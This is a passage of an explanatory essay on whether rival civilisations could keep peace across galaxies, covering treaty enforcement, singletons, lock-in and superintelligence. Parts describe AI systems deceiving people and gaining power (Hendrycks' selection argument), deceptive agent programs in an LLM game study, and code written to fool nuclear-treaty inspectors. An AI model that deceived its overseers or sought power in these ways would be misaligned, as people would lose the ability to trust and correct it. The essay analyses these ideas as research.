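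Assadi concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident in at least one remedy. This slightly overstates the confidence required, since 80% confidence at each step lowers the bound to 0.8%. However, the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier remedies having failed. Someone who expects treaties to work 80% of the time in general should expect a lower success rate among powers that have already failed to form a government, because whatever stopped them would probably obstruct treaties too.

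### Why rational rivals fight

Assadi takes much of his account of failed agreements from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have shared. Suppose that A and B dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. Both sides then prefer peace to war if A's share $x$ satisfies

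$$p-c_A\ \le\ x\ \le\ p+c_B.$$

If side A has a 60% chance of winning a war over territory, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the territory's value, both sides do better with any division that gives A between 50% and 70% than they would by fighting. They can even settle disputes over things they can't divide. In Fearon's example, rivals for the throne of Spain could draw lots weighted by their chances of winning a war.

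Private information can remove this overlap. Suppose each side has secret weapons and believes it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then insists on at least 65%, and no division satisfies both. Revealing the weapons might resolve the disagreement, but it might also make them useless. The United States, for instance, would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy find them. A galaxy's defenders would have the same difficulty, because much of their safety would come from hidden factories and habitats that move unpredictably.

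Rivals who agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if they can't make binding promises. Suppose A accepts 60% of the territory, and owning it raises A's chance of winning a later war from 60% to 80%. If B's losses from a war would be worth 10% of the territory, A could then demand up to 90%, because B could expect only 10% from fighting. B can expect 30% if it fights straight away, so it may prefer to do that unless it would keep its 40% for a long time before A's next demand. Both sides would be better off if A could commit to not demanding more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

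Civilisations in two fully settled galaxies might be able to negotiate peace fairly easily. If conquest consumes as many resources as Millidge thinks, both sides would prefer many possible divisions of territory to war, including the current one. Unclaimed galaxies are a more serious problem because whoever settles them grows stronger, so each side has reason to doubt that the other will keep leaving them unsettled.

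### Governing a commons without a ruler

The political economist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people protecting a shared resource without a state managing it or turning it into private property. These cases disproved the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people would otherwise ruin any resource they share. In one case that Assadi describes, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered locations, spaced so that one boat would not spoil another's catch. Each licensed fisher drew a location by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land in similar ways for centuries. Countries can also protect a resource they share, as they did when they agreed to limit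 the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The boundary between this kind of cooperation and government is blurred. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Bostrom would probably call either cooperation or government a singleton if it were strong enough.

Civilisations could copy some of Alanya's rules. Two powers could divide unclaimed galaxies by lot, or each could take those nearest to it. The second rule is simple enough that both might guess it without communicating. They couldn't take turns, because moving to a different galaxy takes millions of years. The main difficulty is enforcement, because civilisations couldn't discover violations as quickly as Alanya's fishers do. A fisher who takes someone else's spot will probably meet its rightful user that morning.

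### Five million years before a punishment

A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that breaking a treaty gains a power $g$ per year, and that once punishment arrives, $L$ years later, the power loses $\ell$ per year for good. If it discounts the future at a rate $r$, it does better to keep the treaty when

$$e^{-rL}>\frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

If punishment takes away as much per year as cheating gained, the right-hand side is a half, so the power must care at least half as much about what happens after $L$ years as about what happens today.

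| Parties to the treaty | Earliest punishment after a breach | Highest yearly discount rate at which both comply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and a colony at Gliese 581, 20.4 light years away | 41 years | 1.7% |
| Two powers on opposite rims of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 0.00035% |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 5 million years | 0.000014% |

These figures assume that the victim notices the breach as soon as light from it arrives, and punishes it with something that travels at the speed of light. A government's discount rate must also include the chance that it will collapse before the punishment arrives. If a government has one chance in a thousand of collapsing each year, and doesn't care what happens to its successors, it has reason to keep such treaties only with powers within about 350 light years.

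A civilisation that expected to last 10 billion years might be patient enough, since 5 million years is only 0.05% of that. But patience doesn't help if the punishment is too weak. If defence is strong, a power that seizes an unclaimed galaxy in breach of a treaty can probably keep it, so $\ell$ may be close to zero, and at zero no amount of patience is enough. Two of Assadi's remedies therefore conflict, because strong defence makes it safe to cheat one's neighbours as well as to ignore them. The victim could punish the cheat by refusing to share any more knowledge, but mature civilisations might have little left to teach each other.

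Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed a way to strengthen environmental treaties, which Assadi thinks could also work for peace treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum and forfeit it if it broke the rules. Similarly, two galaxies could each place a valuable colony inside the other. Andromeda could seize the Milky Way's colony as soon as it saw a breach, which would halve the delay to 2.5 million years and impose a penalty that strong home defences could not prevent. But each side would then have a foreign base in its own galaxy, at the range where defenders have the smallest advantage.

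Checking for breaches would also be hard, since the probe that starts the settlement of a galaxy could be tiny. And there might not be time to negotiate a treaty. Ten rounds of offers and replies between the Milky Way and Andromeda would take 50 million years. In that time, colonists travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach every galaxy within about 50 million light years.

Shared values are the only means of coordination that doesn't depend on messages. Assadi gives several reasons why values might converge. Political disagreements may be mostly about facts, which better research would settle. There may be moral truths that any careful inquirer can find, or people's values might converge after enough reflection. Two galaxies could reach the same answer separately through any of these processes. Prosperity might also help, because people value each additional gain less as they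 get richer, so someone who already owns a galaxy may not want to fight for another.

This would be enough if it applied to everyone. But Assadi notes that the tendency to become satisfied is part of present human psychology and could change. A few colonists who were never satisfied would find the unclaimed galaxies poorly guarded because everyone else was content.

### Two arguments for staying at home

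The writer Phil Torres thinks delays would make peace impossible even between nearby stars. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argued that natural selection and self-modification would divide settlers into species with different minds and ideologies, until some doubted whether others were conscious. These species would struggle to understand one another's intentions. A colony that armed itself for protection would alarm its neighbours, who would arm themselves in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war between parties that all want peace.

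The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that people escape such fear by submitting to a common ruler, the "Leviathan". Torres doubts that this could work in space, because police would arrive too late to be of use. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581 from Earth, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to return. Forethought makes a similar point about "galactic anarchy", its term for a future in which everyone sets up their own kind of society in space.

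Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. Among billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Defences have also tended to lag behind new weapons, and one short period of weakness could be fatal. A colony might therefore attack a peaceful neighbour merely because it could become dangerous later. In an academic paper quoted in the 2018 essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, Torres concludes that "the longer the delay, the better".

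This argument is weaker for galaxies than for neighbouring stars. If a beam hit the Milky Way from the direction of Andromeda, there would be few suspects. A surprise attack across 2.5 million light years would also be much less likely to succeed.

Torres's work drew on *Dark Skies*, by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, before the book came out in 2020. Crawford (2022) summarises its case in *Brightening the Skies*. Deudney supports space science, asteroid defence and satellites that monitor compliance with treaties, but opposes space colonies, mining and large structures. He warns that colonies might fight one another or Earth, and that whoever could steer an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one into it. Colonists might eventually evolve into beings with little in common with humans, and might even wipe humans out. He derives his predictions from 12 propositions about geopolitics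 and, according to The Space Review, would postpone settlement for at least several centuries. In a passage that Perkovich (2022) quotes, he complains that people have paid little attention to whether large-scale violence would accompany expansion.

Deudney writes mainly about the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours, so his pessimism is about politics rather than the speed of light. Because people have failed to overcome anarchy on Earth, where conditions are comparatively favourable, he does not expect them to succeed in harsher places.

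Crawford agrees that anarchic expansion would be dangerous, but argues that humanity has to solve this problem on Earth anyway to survive, and could then use the same methods in space. He favours a federation that deals only with matters its members can't handle alone. Deudney has also argued that nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly require some form of substantial world government. So they agree on much of the remedy, and disagree mainly about whether people are likely to adopt it.

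A federation needs its members to feel they belong together. The international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau pointed out that Americans already saw themselves as a people before they created their federal state, and argued that a world community would have to come before a world state. Crawford hopes that seeing Earth from space will encourage such a feeling. If he is right, it might last for a while among settlers on Mars, but it's hard to see what would sustain it among people whose ancestors left for another galaxy millions of years ago. Their votes would also take millions of years to reach the centre, so they could not take part in any decision that had to be made sooner.

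### Ćirković's city-states

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accuses Torres of treating very different kinds of settlement as the same. He argues that delays of hours within the Solar System are trivial, and that ancient empires managed with delays of years, which would matter even less to people with longer lives. He accepts that at least some of the consequences Torres describes would follow, but only when delays reach thousands of years or more. This is a good defence of colonies on Mars, but much of Torres's argument still applies to intergalactic settlement.

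His case against war is more relevant to galaxies. Like Millidge, he expects defenders to have the advantage, and he adds that invaders would have easier targets. Even if colonists had settled 99% of a galaxy's stars, about a billion would still be undefended. Zealots who wanted to spread their beliefs would do better to broadcast them than to send an army. If he is right, conquest would be unattractive, but civilisations could still race for the undefended stars.

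Ćirković also objects to staying at home on moral grounds. If diversity inevitably leads to war, a government has as much reason to suppress diversity on Earth, where enemies can easily reach one another. He finds this conclusion repugnant. Renouncing space would also leave it to any other species that chose differently.

His most ambitious claim is that advanced civilisations would lose the desire to conquer. Natural selection produced aggression and the urge to fill every niche, and he expects minds that no longer reproduce biologically to lose both. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) had earlier contrasted two kinds of civilisation. An "empire-state" keeps spreading and uses the resources of an ever larger region. A "city-state" stays compact, tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible, and sends small probes to monitor the rest of the galaxy.

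He gives several reasons for expecting city-states. A civilisation that spreads out waits longer for its own messages, which makes it less efficient. It also doesn't need to leave home for energy. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the white dwarf, neutron star or black hole that remains could supply at least ten times as much. Rulers who built forces for conquest would be tempted to use them against their own citizens. Human history, which he admits is his weakest evidence, contains countless city-states but at most about two dozen empires.

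Most civilisations may behave this way, but rivalry depends on the exceptions. If 999 civilisations in a thousand stayed at home, the remaining one could take the galaxies the others left empty. Ćirković mentions that city-states might stop such an empire-builder from expanding, but to do so between galaxies they would need to station forces far from home, and would start to look like empires themselves.

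He also relies on selection when it helps his argument. Torres worries that space would fill with minds of every sort. In reply, he imagines one mind that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make spaceships. He says the spaceship-maker would easily win and fill the universe with its values. This is a small-scale version of Hanson's argument, and it works just as well if the minds have no biological drives.

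### A ban on leaving

A city-state could also arise by force, if a world government banned interstellar colonisation, a temptation Hanson describes in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. Independent colonies would threaten both the government's policies and its leaders' status. Sharing power with the colonists wouldn't solve the problem, since they could take part as equals only if everyone else waited years for their votes.

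Hanson thinks it would be very hard to let colonies leave and still control them, and that having more colonies would make it harder. If each colony independently has a 1% chance of breaking away and expanding without restraint, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten colonies, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. A reader of his post wondered why a governor and garrison 25 light years away would keep obeying orders when replacements would take generations to arrive.

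In a follow-up, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson describes four possible long-term outcomes:

- expeditions leave freely and soon fill the galaxy with diverse, competing cultures;
- a catastrophe ends civilisation on Earth for good;
- expeditions leave, but Earth constrains them permanently;
- an entrenched world government prevents anyone from leaving.

He considers permanently constrained colonies "pretty unlikely" and sees an entrenched government as the biggest obstacle to expansion. Such a government wouldn't need to be especially clever, because once technology had stopped improving, it would only have to maintain its powers and its control of Earth. It would be a singleton that could last without a superintelligence, but only by not expanding into the rest of the universe.

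Even that would be difficult. One reader asked whether any such government could last for the half a billion years that Earth will remain suitable for advanced life. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of failure below about one in 720 million. Hanson himself expects civilisations to rise and fall, and each collapse would give someone a chance to leave before the next government took over.

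*Governments might prefer bringing resources back* starts from the claim that no government in the Solar System could control colonies for long beyond, at most, the closest handful of stars. Instead of founding settlements that it would lose, a government might prefer to send machines to bring back raw materials for use at home. This could work for nearby stars, provided that the machines never became colonists themselves. A delivery from Andromeda would arrive at least 5 million years after the order went out.

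### What a government could settle before departure

A singleton on Earth might well form without a superintelligence. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar surge could take a modern country from 15% to 95%, perhaps enough to conquer the rest of the world. A country could also gain such a lead if its rivals stagnated. National elites might also hand over power gradually, or a new ideology might unite people whom existing states could not. In the year 600, someone predicting who would rule the whole of the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia or Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

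Such a singleton could probably govern the Solar System, and perhaps a few nearby stars. To govern other galaxies, it would have to rely on something like Bostrom's proposal, in which colonists pass on a desire to obey its laws. Nobody knows how to ensure that minds of roughly human ability would do this for a thousand years, let alone 2.5 million. A singleton could therefore form without a superintelligence before intergalactic expansion, but it probably couldn't outlast that expansion.

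A government might still influence how colonists divided the galaxies if it acted before they left. While messages between all the future colonists took no more than a few hours, they could draw lots for the galaxies, as the fishers of Alanya did for fishing spots, and the government could inspect every launch. If each group then flew directly to its own galaxies and could defend them easily, the division might hold for a long time without enforcement. But if a group later decided to take more than its share, there would be no police to stop it from reaching galaxies that nobody had reached yet, and civilisations from elsewhere would never have agreed to the draw.

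## What a superintelligence would change

A government of ordinary minds could divide the galaxies before its colonists left, but it couldn't make their descendants keep to the division. Superintelligent machines might be able to, because they could copy themselves exactly, restore old versions of themselves and perhaps let others inspect how they work. Some of these abilities could also make competition fiercer.

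### How long a lead lasts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for it to take control of the world. Assadi describes the usual mechanism, in which a machine as good as humans at AI engineering could redesign itself, something people can't do with their own brains. The new version would be better at the job, so further improvements would come faster, until extra effort brought little return. Growth economists are generally reluctant to predict anything so dramatic, but some of their standard models allow it if machines can do every kind of work.

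Assadi also points out that several countries or AI systems might take off together or in quick succession, in which case none would get far enough ahead to rule the others. How close together they would have to be depends on how fast they grow. Shulman (2010) writes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that standard models suggest an economy of copied minds could double every few weeks or less. If it doubled every three weeks, a rival one month behind would have 37% of the leader's output, and one a year behind would have about 1/170,000. If it grew 3% a year, a rival one year behind would have about 97%.

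So a small lead could put one power in charge of Earth, but it would matter much less between galaxies. Suppose that two civilisations arise independently, $D$ light years apart, and that each spreads at a fraction $\beta$ of the speed of light. If the older one has a head start of more than $D/\beta$ years, its colonists arrive before the younger one exists, and there is no rival. If its head start $\Delta$ is shorter than that, the two frontiers eventually meet. By then the younger civilisation has been spreading for

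$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{D}{\beta}-\Delta\right)\ \text{years}.$$

If two civilisations start 500 million light years apart and expand at almost the speed of light, and all head starts up to 500 million years are equally likely, there is only a 0.4% chance that the younger one has had less than a million years to develop when they meet. If technology stops improving within a million years, as Hanson assumes, the older civilisation will have more territory by then but almost never better weapons. The younger one will also have had plenty of time to build a superintelligence if it wanted one.

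### Loyalty without messages

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could preserve a detailed set of values, and run institutions devoted to them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. This is called "lock-in".

Values change in human societies partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Writing values down doesn't fully solve this, because some of the meaning is always lost. Assadi notes that machine minds need not age and that anyone could copy them like other software. Such minds could preserve very complex values by correcting errors in storage and responding intelligently to physical threats. If one mind's values drifted, its operators might reset it to an earlier state.

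Storing a colony's values is the easy part of preserving them. Suppose a colony keeps 101 copies of a file that describes its values, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, the colony compares the copies and sets every bit to the majority value. The chance that a given bit flips in most copies in the same year is about $10^{-73}$. For a file of a million gigabytes kept for 10 billion years, the chance of even one permanent error is about $10^{-47}$.

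This assumes that the copies fail independently. The vote can't correct a fault that affects all 101 copies at once or a mistake in the original. Even a perfect file doesn't determine what the values require in a situation nobody foresaw.

Experience can also change the values of a mind that starts with the right ones. Shulman describes how to prevent this in emulations, the software minds that Bostrom calls uploads. Testers put copies of one emulation through staged situations and inspect its software directly. They save the version they trust and staff a bureaucracy or army with copies of it. Each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it, so its values don't have time to change. The copies have to accept being deleted when they are replaced.

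Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at every job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that a large mind keeps its values in a small, separate file. This matters for Shulman's later guess that an instruction to create happy lives would add only a billionth to a probe's data. If values are spread throughout a mind, keeping them unchanged means keeping much of the rest of the mind unchanged too, and a loyal colony might be bad at adapting to new places. The problem would be smaller for colonists whose technology had stopped improving, since they would have less to learn.

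If lock-in works, colonies of one civilisation could cooperate without sending messages. Colonists in Andromeda who ran the same minds as colonists in the Milky Way could predict what the others would do in a given situation by asking what they would do themselves. But their information about the Milky Way would be 2.5 million years old, so they would need a policy that didn't depend on recent news, such as a fixed division of the galaxies.

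Lock-in would preserve the differences between civilisations that started with different values, ruling out the gradual convergence that Assadi mentions as one route to cooperation.

### Fast copying and selection

Copying minds could also intensify selection. In Shulman's account, people keep copying any emulation that earns more than it costs to run, until wages barely cover the rent on the computers. A modestly more productive lineage can then outbid the others for hardware, and any of those that depend on wages can no longer afford to run.

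Shulman expects the winners to be "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation when it was at its most alert, run a copy for each short task and then delete the copy. He thinks this might increase productivity severalfold. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

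Some people might already be willing to live like this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. If some of the people emulated believed that the person survives, selection could start with them.

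A country could ban such practices, but when economies double within weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be able to overpower it. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the process.

Fast copying also undermines one reason to expect little selection between galaxies, that direct flights involve so few generations. A type with a 1% advantage takes 1,390 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. If minds copied themselves once a day, that would take less than four years. At 99% of light speed, a trip to Andromeda lasts about 356,000 years for those on board, long enough for 130 million daily generations. A direct flight therefore limits selection only if the passengers are switched off or something else prevents them from changing.

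Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied a similar argument to AI in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, newer versions keep many features of older ones, and firms and armies adopt the systems that serve them best. He expects this process to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants that. Developers could refuse to copy a system that had become dangerous, but competition could deter them, just as it might deter a country from banning superorganisms.

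Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how far this process would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observes that in both evolution and human organisations, values are shared much more at small scales than at large ones. The parts of a brain share more than the members of a species do, and the members of a firm share more than the members of a nation. He argues that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination, and that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He expects groups somewhat larger than today's, but none as large as a civilisation.

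This is a good reply where courts can enforce agreements, but in Hanson's own model of colonisation nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis. Colonists could not rely on property rights and contracts, so shared values would be more useful at the frontier than on Earth.

If Shulman is right, the groups that win are also good at keeping their values fixed. Selection might therefore change values rapidly for a few years and then hardly at all, while the superorganisms went on competing for galaxies. Their values would depend on who won the early contest. Shulman worries that groups in that contest would have to adopt risky changes to their minds, including some that might cause insanity or alter their values, because any group that refused could be priced out of existence. He therefore wants people to select and test the first emulations very carefully, so that benevolent ones can form a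 singleton before anyone disperses into space.

### Treaties enforced by machines

Rival powers might keep their different values and still agree not to fight or race. Shulman suggests how copies could police such an agreement between two nations that distrust each other. Each nation's government consists of copies from one lineage, and both lineages supply members for joint inspection teams. The teams run inside a publicly readable program that protects them from tampering. Each member can raise the alarm independently. To prevent spying, the teams send only short public messages, and their members regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they have seen.

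Assadi describes a related proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. The hardest problem with intergalactic treaties is that punishment comes too late and strong defences protect the cheat. A treaty bot stationed in the unclaimed galaxy could solve this by stopping intruders as they arrived, because the bot would then have the advantage of defence. It would have to get there before any cheat did. It would also have to be powerful enough to hold a galaxy, so its builders would need to be very sure of its loyalty.

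A contest in 2015 gives some idea of how hard that would be. Entrants to the annual Underhanded C Contest write code that looks harmless to expert readers but isn't. That year's scenario, developed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, involved two countries dismantling nuclear weapons. The inspectors' software compared each object with a reference object and reported only "yes" for a weapon or "no" for anything else. Contestants had to make it report "yes" for fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept. The winner's program changed the number of bytes it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead.

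A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved. A superintelligence would be better at finding such traps, but the other side might also have a superintelligence, which could set traps that the first one would miss.

Assadi is not convinced that AI systems will be able to make promises without a third party by showing each other their code, as some writers expect. If future systems resemble scaled-up versions of today's, their behaviour will come from huge collections of learned numbers that no engineer wrote. They might understand and control their own workings little better than people understand and control their brains. He allows that such systems could later redesign themselves to be more transparent, because this would help them cooperate. He also mentions zero-knowledge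 proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing anything else. In principle, a power might use one to show that its defences could survive an attack without revealing where they were.

Distance weakens all these methods. The Milky Way could send Andromeda the code of a perfectly trustworthy government, but that wouldn't prove it was running the code. A zero-knowledge proof about a list of weapons has the same weakness, since the list might be false. To check, Andromeda would need inspectors in the Milky Way, but their hosts would control everything around them for millions of years.

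Researchers have begun to use language models to study how AI agents cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had models submit programs to play for them, and each side could read the other's program. Some programs cooperated, but others were deceptive, so readable code did not guarantee honesty.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores more by betraying the other, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both betray. The opponents included simple strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, which varied between tournaments up to 75%. The usual payoffs are 5 points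 for betraying a cooperator, 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for mutual betrayal and none for the player betrayed. With these payoffs, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a betrayal is worthwhile only if another round is at least 50% likely.

The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, discussing how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile players, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving.

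The differences between companies suggest that an AI system's willingness to cooperate depends on how its makers trained it, not just on its ability. But the experiments provide very little evidence about superintelligences. The models had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about this game. They played for points, had only two possible moves and found out straight away what the other side had done.

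### Copying a rival's strategy

If treaties fail, a civilisation might still protect its share of the universe by copying whatever its rivals do. Christiano examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asking whether humans with trustworthy AI could keep their influence while other AI systems pursued different goals. The assumption is that both sides can use any strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, in proportion to their resources. A group that begins with 30% of the resources should then end up with about 30% of the influence, whatever it values.

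The argument holds exactly for two equal players whose shares always add up to one. Each can do anything the other can, so neither can push the other's average share below half. If something similar held between galaxies, competition might continue indefinitely without favouring any particular values. A side that wanted art would race, arm itself and bargain exactly as the Locusts did, and use its share for art later.

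The copying might be unpleasant. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Greenblatt mentions that people might have to stay in a sealed bunker and avoid almost all outside ideas. Copying also requires both sides to have similar abilities, since a civilisation of ordinary minds might not understand a superintelligence's strategy well enough to imitate it.

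Wei Dai's objection applies even when abilities are equal. The argument works only if the prize is fixed and the players can do nothing but divide it. He thinks the real world is obviously not like that, because players can also destroy the prize. He illustrates this with a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. If A wins, A scores 3 and B scores 0. If B wins, B scores 3 and A scores 2. If both lose, both score 0.

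A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with the 60% chance of winning now going to B. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B would then score 1.5 on average by passing and 1.8 by pressing, so B would press. A can foresee this:

| A's choice | What happens | A's average score | B's average score |
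|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins (60%) or both lose (40%) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses: B wins (60%) or both lose (40%) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

A surrenders. If B had no button, A would pass and score 2.5 on average, while B would score 1.5. The button therefore doubles B's score, although B never presses it. A has a button too, but can't use it as a threat, because A would rather see B win than take a 40% risk of ruin. The player who cares more about avoiding ruin therefore loses, even when both players have a button.

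Shulman's superorganisms would be well placed to make such threats. In one of his examples, a country can destroy its rival with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants when the rival retaliated. Individuals who wanted to live would be horrified, but a superorganism could quickly replace the lost copies and would regard their deaths as no worse than its daily deletions. Fear of retaliation might not deter a galaxy run by a superorganism.

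A superintelligence might try to protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. This works if the other side learns of the commitment before making one of its own. Superintelligences in two different galaxies might each commit before hearing from the other, and discover millions of years later that they had both committed to fight.

Greenblatt replied that if people fully solved the problem of making AI do what they want, the long-term future would mostly involve dividing a fixed quantity of resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Another participant said that people who invoke strategy-stealing usually treat it as a starting point, then look for reasons it fails and ask how much those reasons matter. He counted only two problems on Christiano's list that arise because players can enlarge or destroy the prize.

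Dai also mentioned that the prize might grow if a civilisation used a very large black hole to absorb the waste heat from its computers, because the amount of entropy (roughly, disorder) that a black hole can hold rises with the square of its mass. Two equal galaxies that pooled their matter would have twice the total capacity they had separately. Each would gain from a merger if it could trust the other to share. But conquest would also become more tempting, since capturing an equal neighbour would quadruple the victor's capacity instead of doubling it.

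### Whether to want a single power

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made one of the best-known arguments for ending competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn \$1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm \$1 a month, so none of them makes any money. Filters costing each farm \$300 a month would stop the pollution and leave each with \$700. But if one owner turned his filter off, he would earn \$999 while the others earned \$699. The others would be tempted to do the same, and if they all did, the lake would be as dirty as before.

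Alexander fears that competition will eventually destroy everything people value that doesn't help them compete. He hopes that a superintelligence with human values will take control and prevent this permanently. But the fish farmers in his example need only a rule and someone to enforce it, and real fishers have made and enforced such rules themselves. His argument for a superintelligence is stronger between galaxies, where civilisations are too far apart to inspect each other.

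Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. He expects AI built with anything like current methods to fill the reachable universe with things of no value. Yet he thinks giving up the technology permanently would be a terrible mistake, because human minds can hold so few ideas at once that they would miss most of what the future could offer.

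Soares also expects that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose to someone who had it. If humanity never built one, he guesses there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower it, a 30% chance that alien-built AI would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe. He admits these figures are very rough. He may be too pessimistic, because aliens who could overpower humanity might prefer to trade with it or leave it alone. He also suspects that meeting aliens would be good on the whole, even though humans would then have less of the universe.

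Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a single power. Caplan considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. Its rulers would never see a better way of life elsewhere, and their country could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. Machines would make such a state much more secure. Shulman points out that loyal copies could provide one observer for every resident and could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

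Hanson defends competition by arguing that things decay without it. Animals age, and legal systems, software and firms also seem to get worse over time. New competitors normally replace them, but a world government would have no competitors. Lock-in protects a government's values from decay, but it doesn't obviously keep the government competent. Soares similarly thinks that, without superintelligence, people of ordinary intelligence could eventually make good use of many stars, provided that groups could always leave and try something new when old institutions failed. A singleton that banned departures would remove that safeguard.

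Competition can't be relied on to produce good results either. Assadi notes that evolution largely produced the present world, which contains many good things, but something can be good at surviving without being worth having. He also thinks that if competition does control history, deliberate attempts to stop it may not achieve much. He suggests that promoting cooperation among several powers may be a better remedy than promoting world government.

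Part of the disagreement is about attitudes to risk. Suppose that any power that fixes its values permanently has a 30% chance of choosing something worthless. A singleton has a 30% chance of wasting everything. Ten independent powers that each hold a tenth of the resources also waste 30% on average, but the chance that all ten fail is about 0.0006%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid total failure should therefore much prefer ten powers, even though having ten doesn't improve the average and may lower it a good deal if they race. The protection against total failure would shrink if all ten came from Earth and used the same methods to build their AI, because they might all make the same mistake.

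Aliens would be less likely to share that mistake. If they exist at roughly the density Hanson and colleagues estimated, a singleton from Earth could ruin only a small part of the reachable universe, although that part would include all of humanity's descendants.
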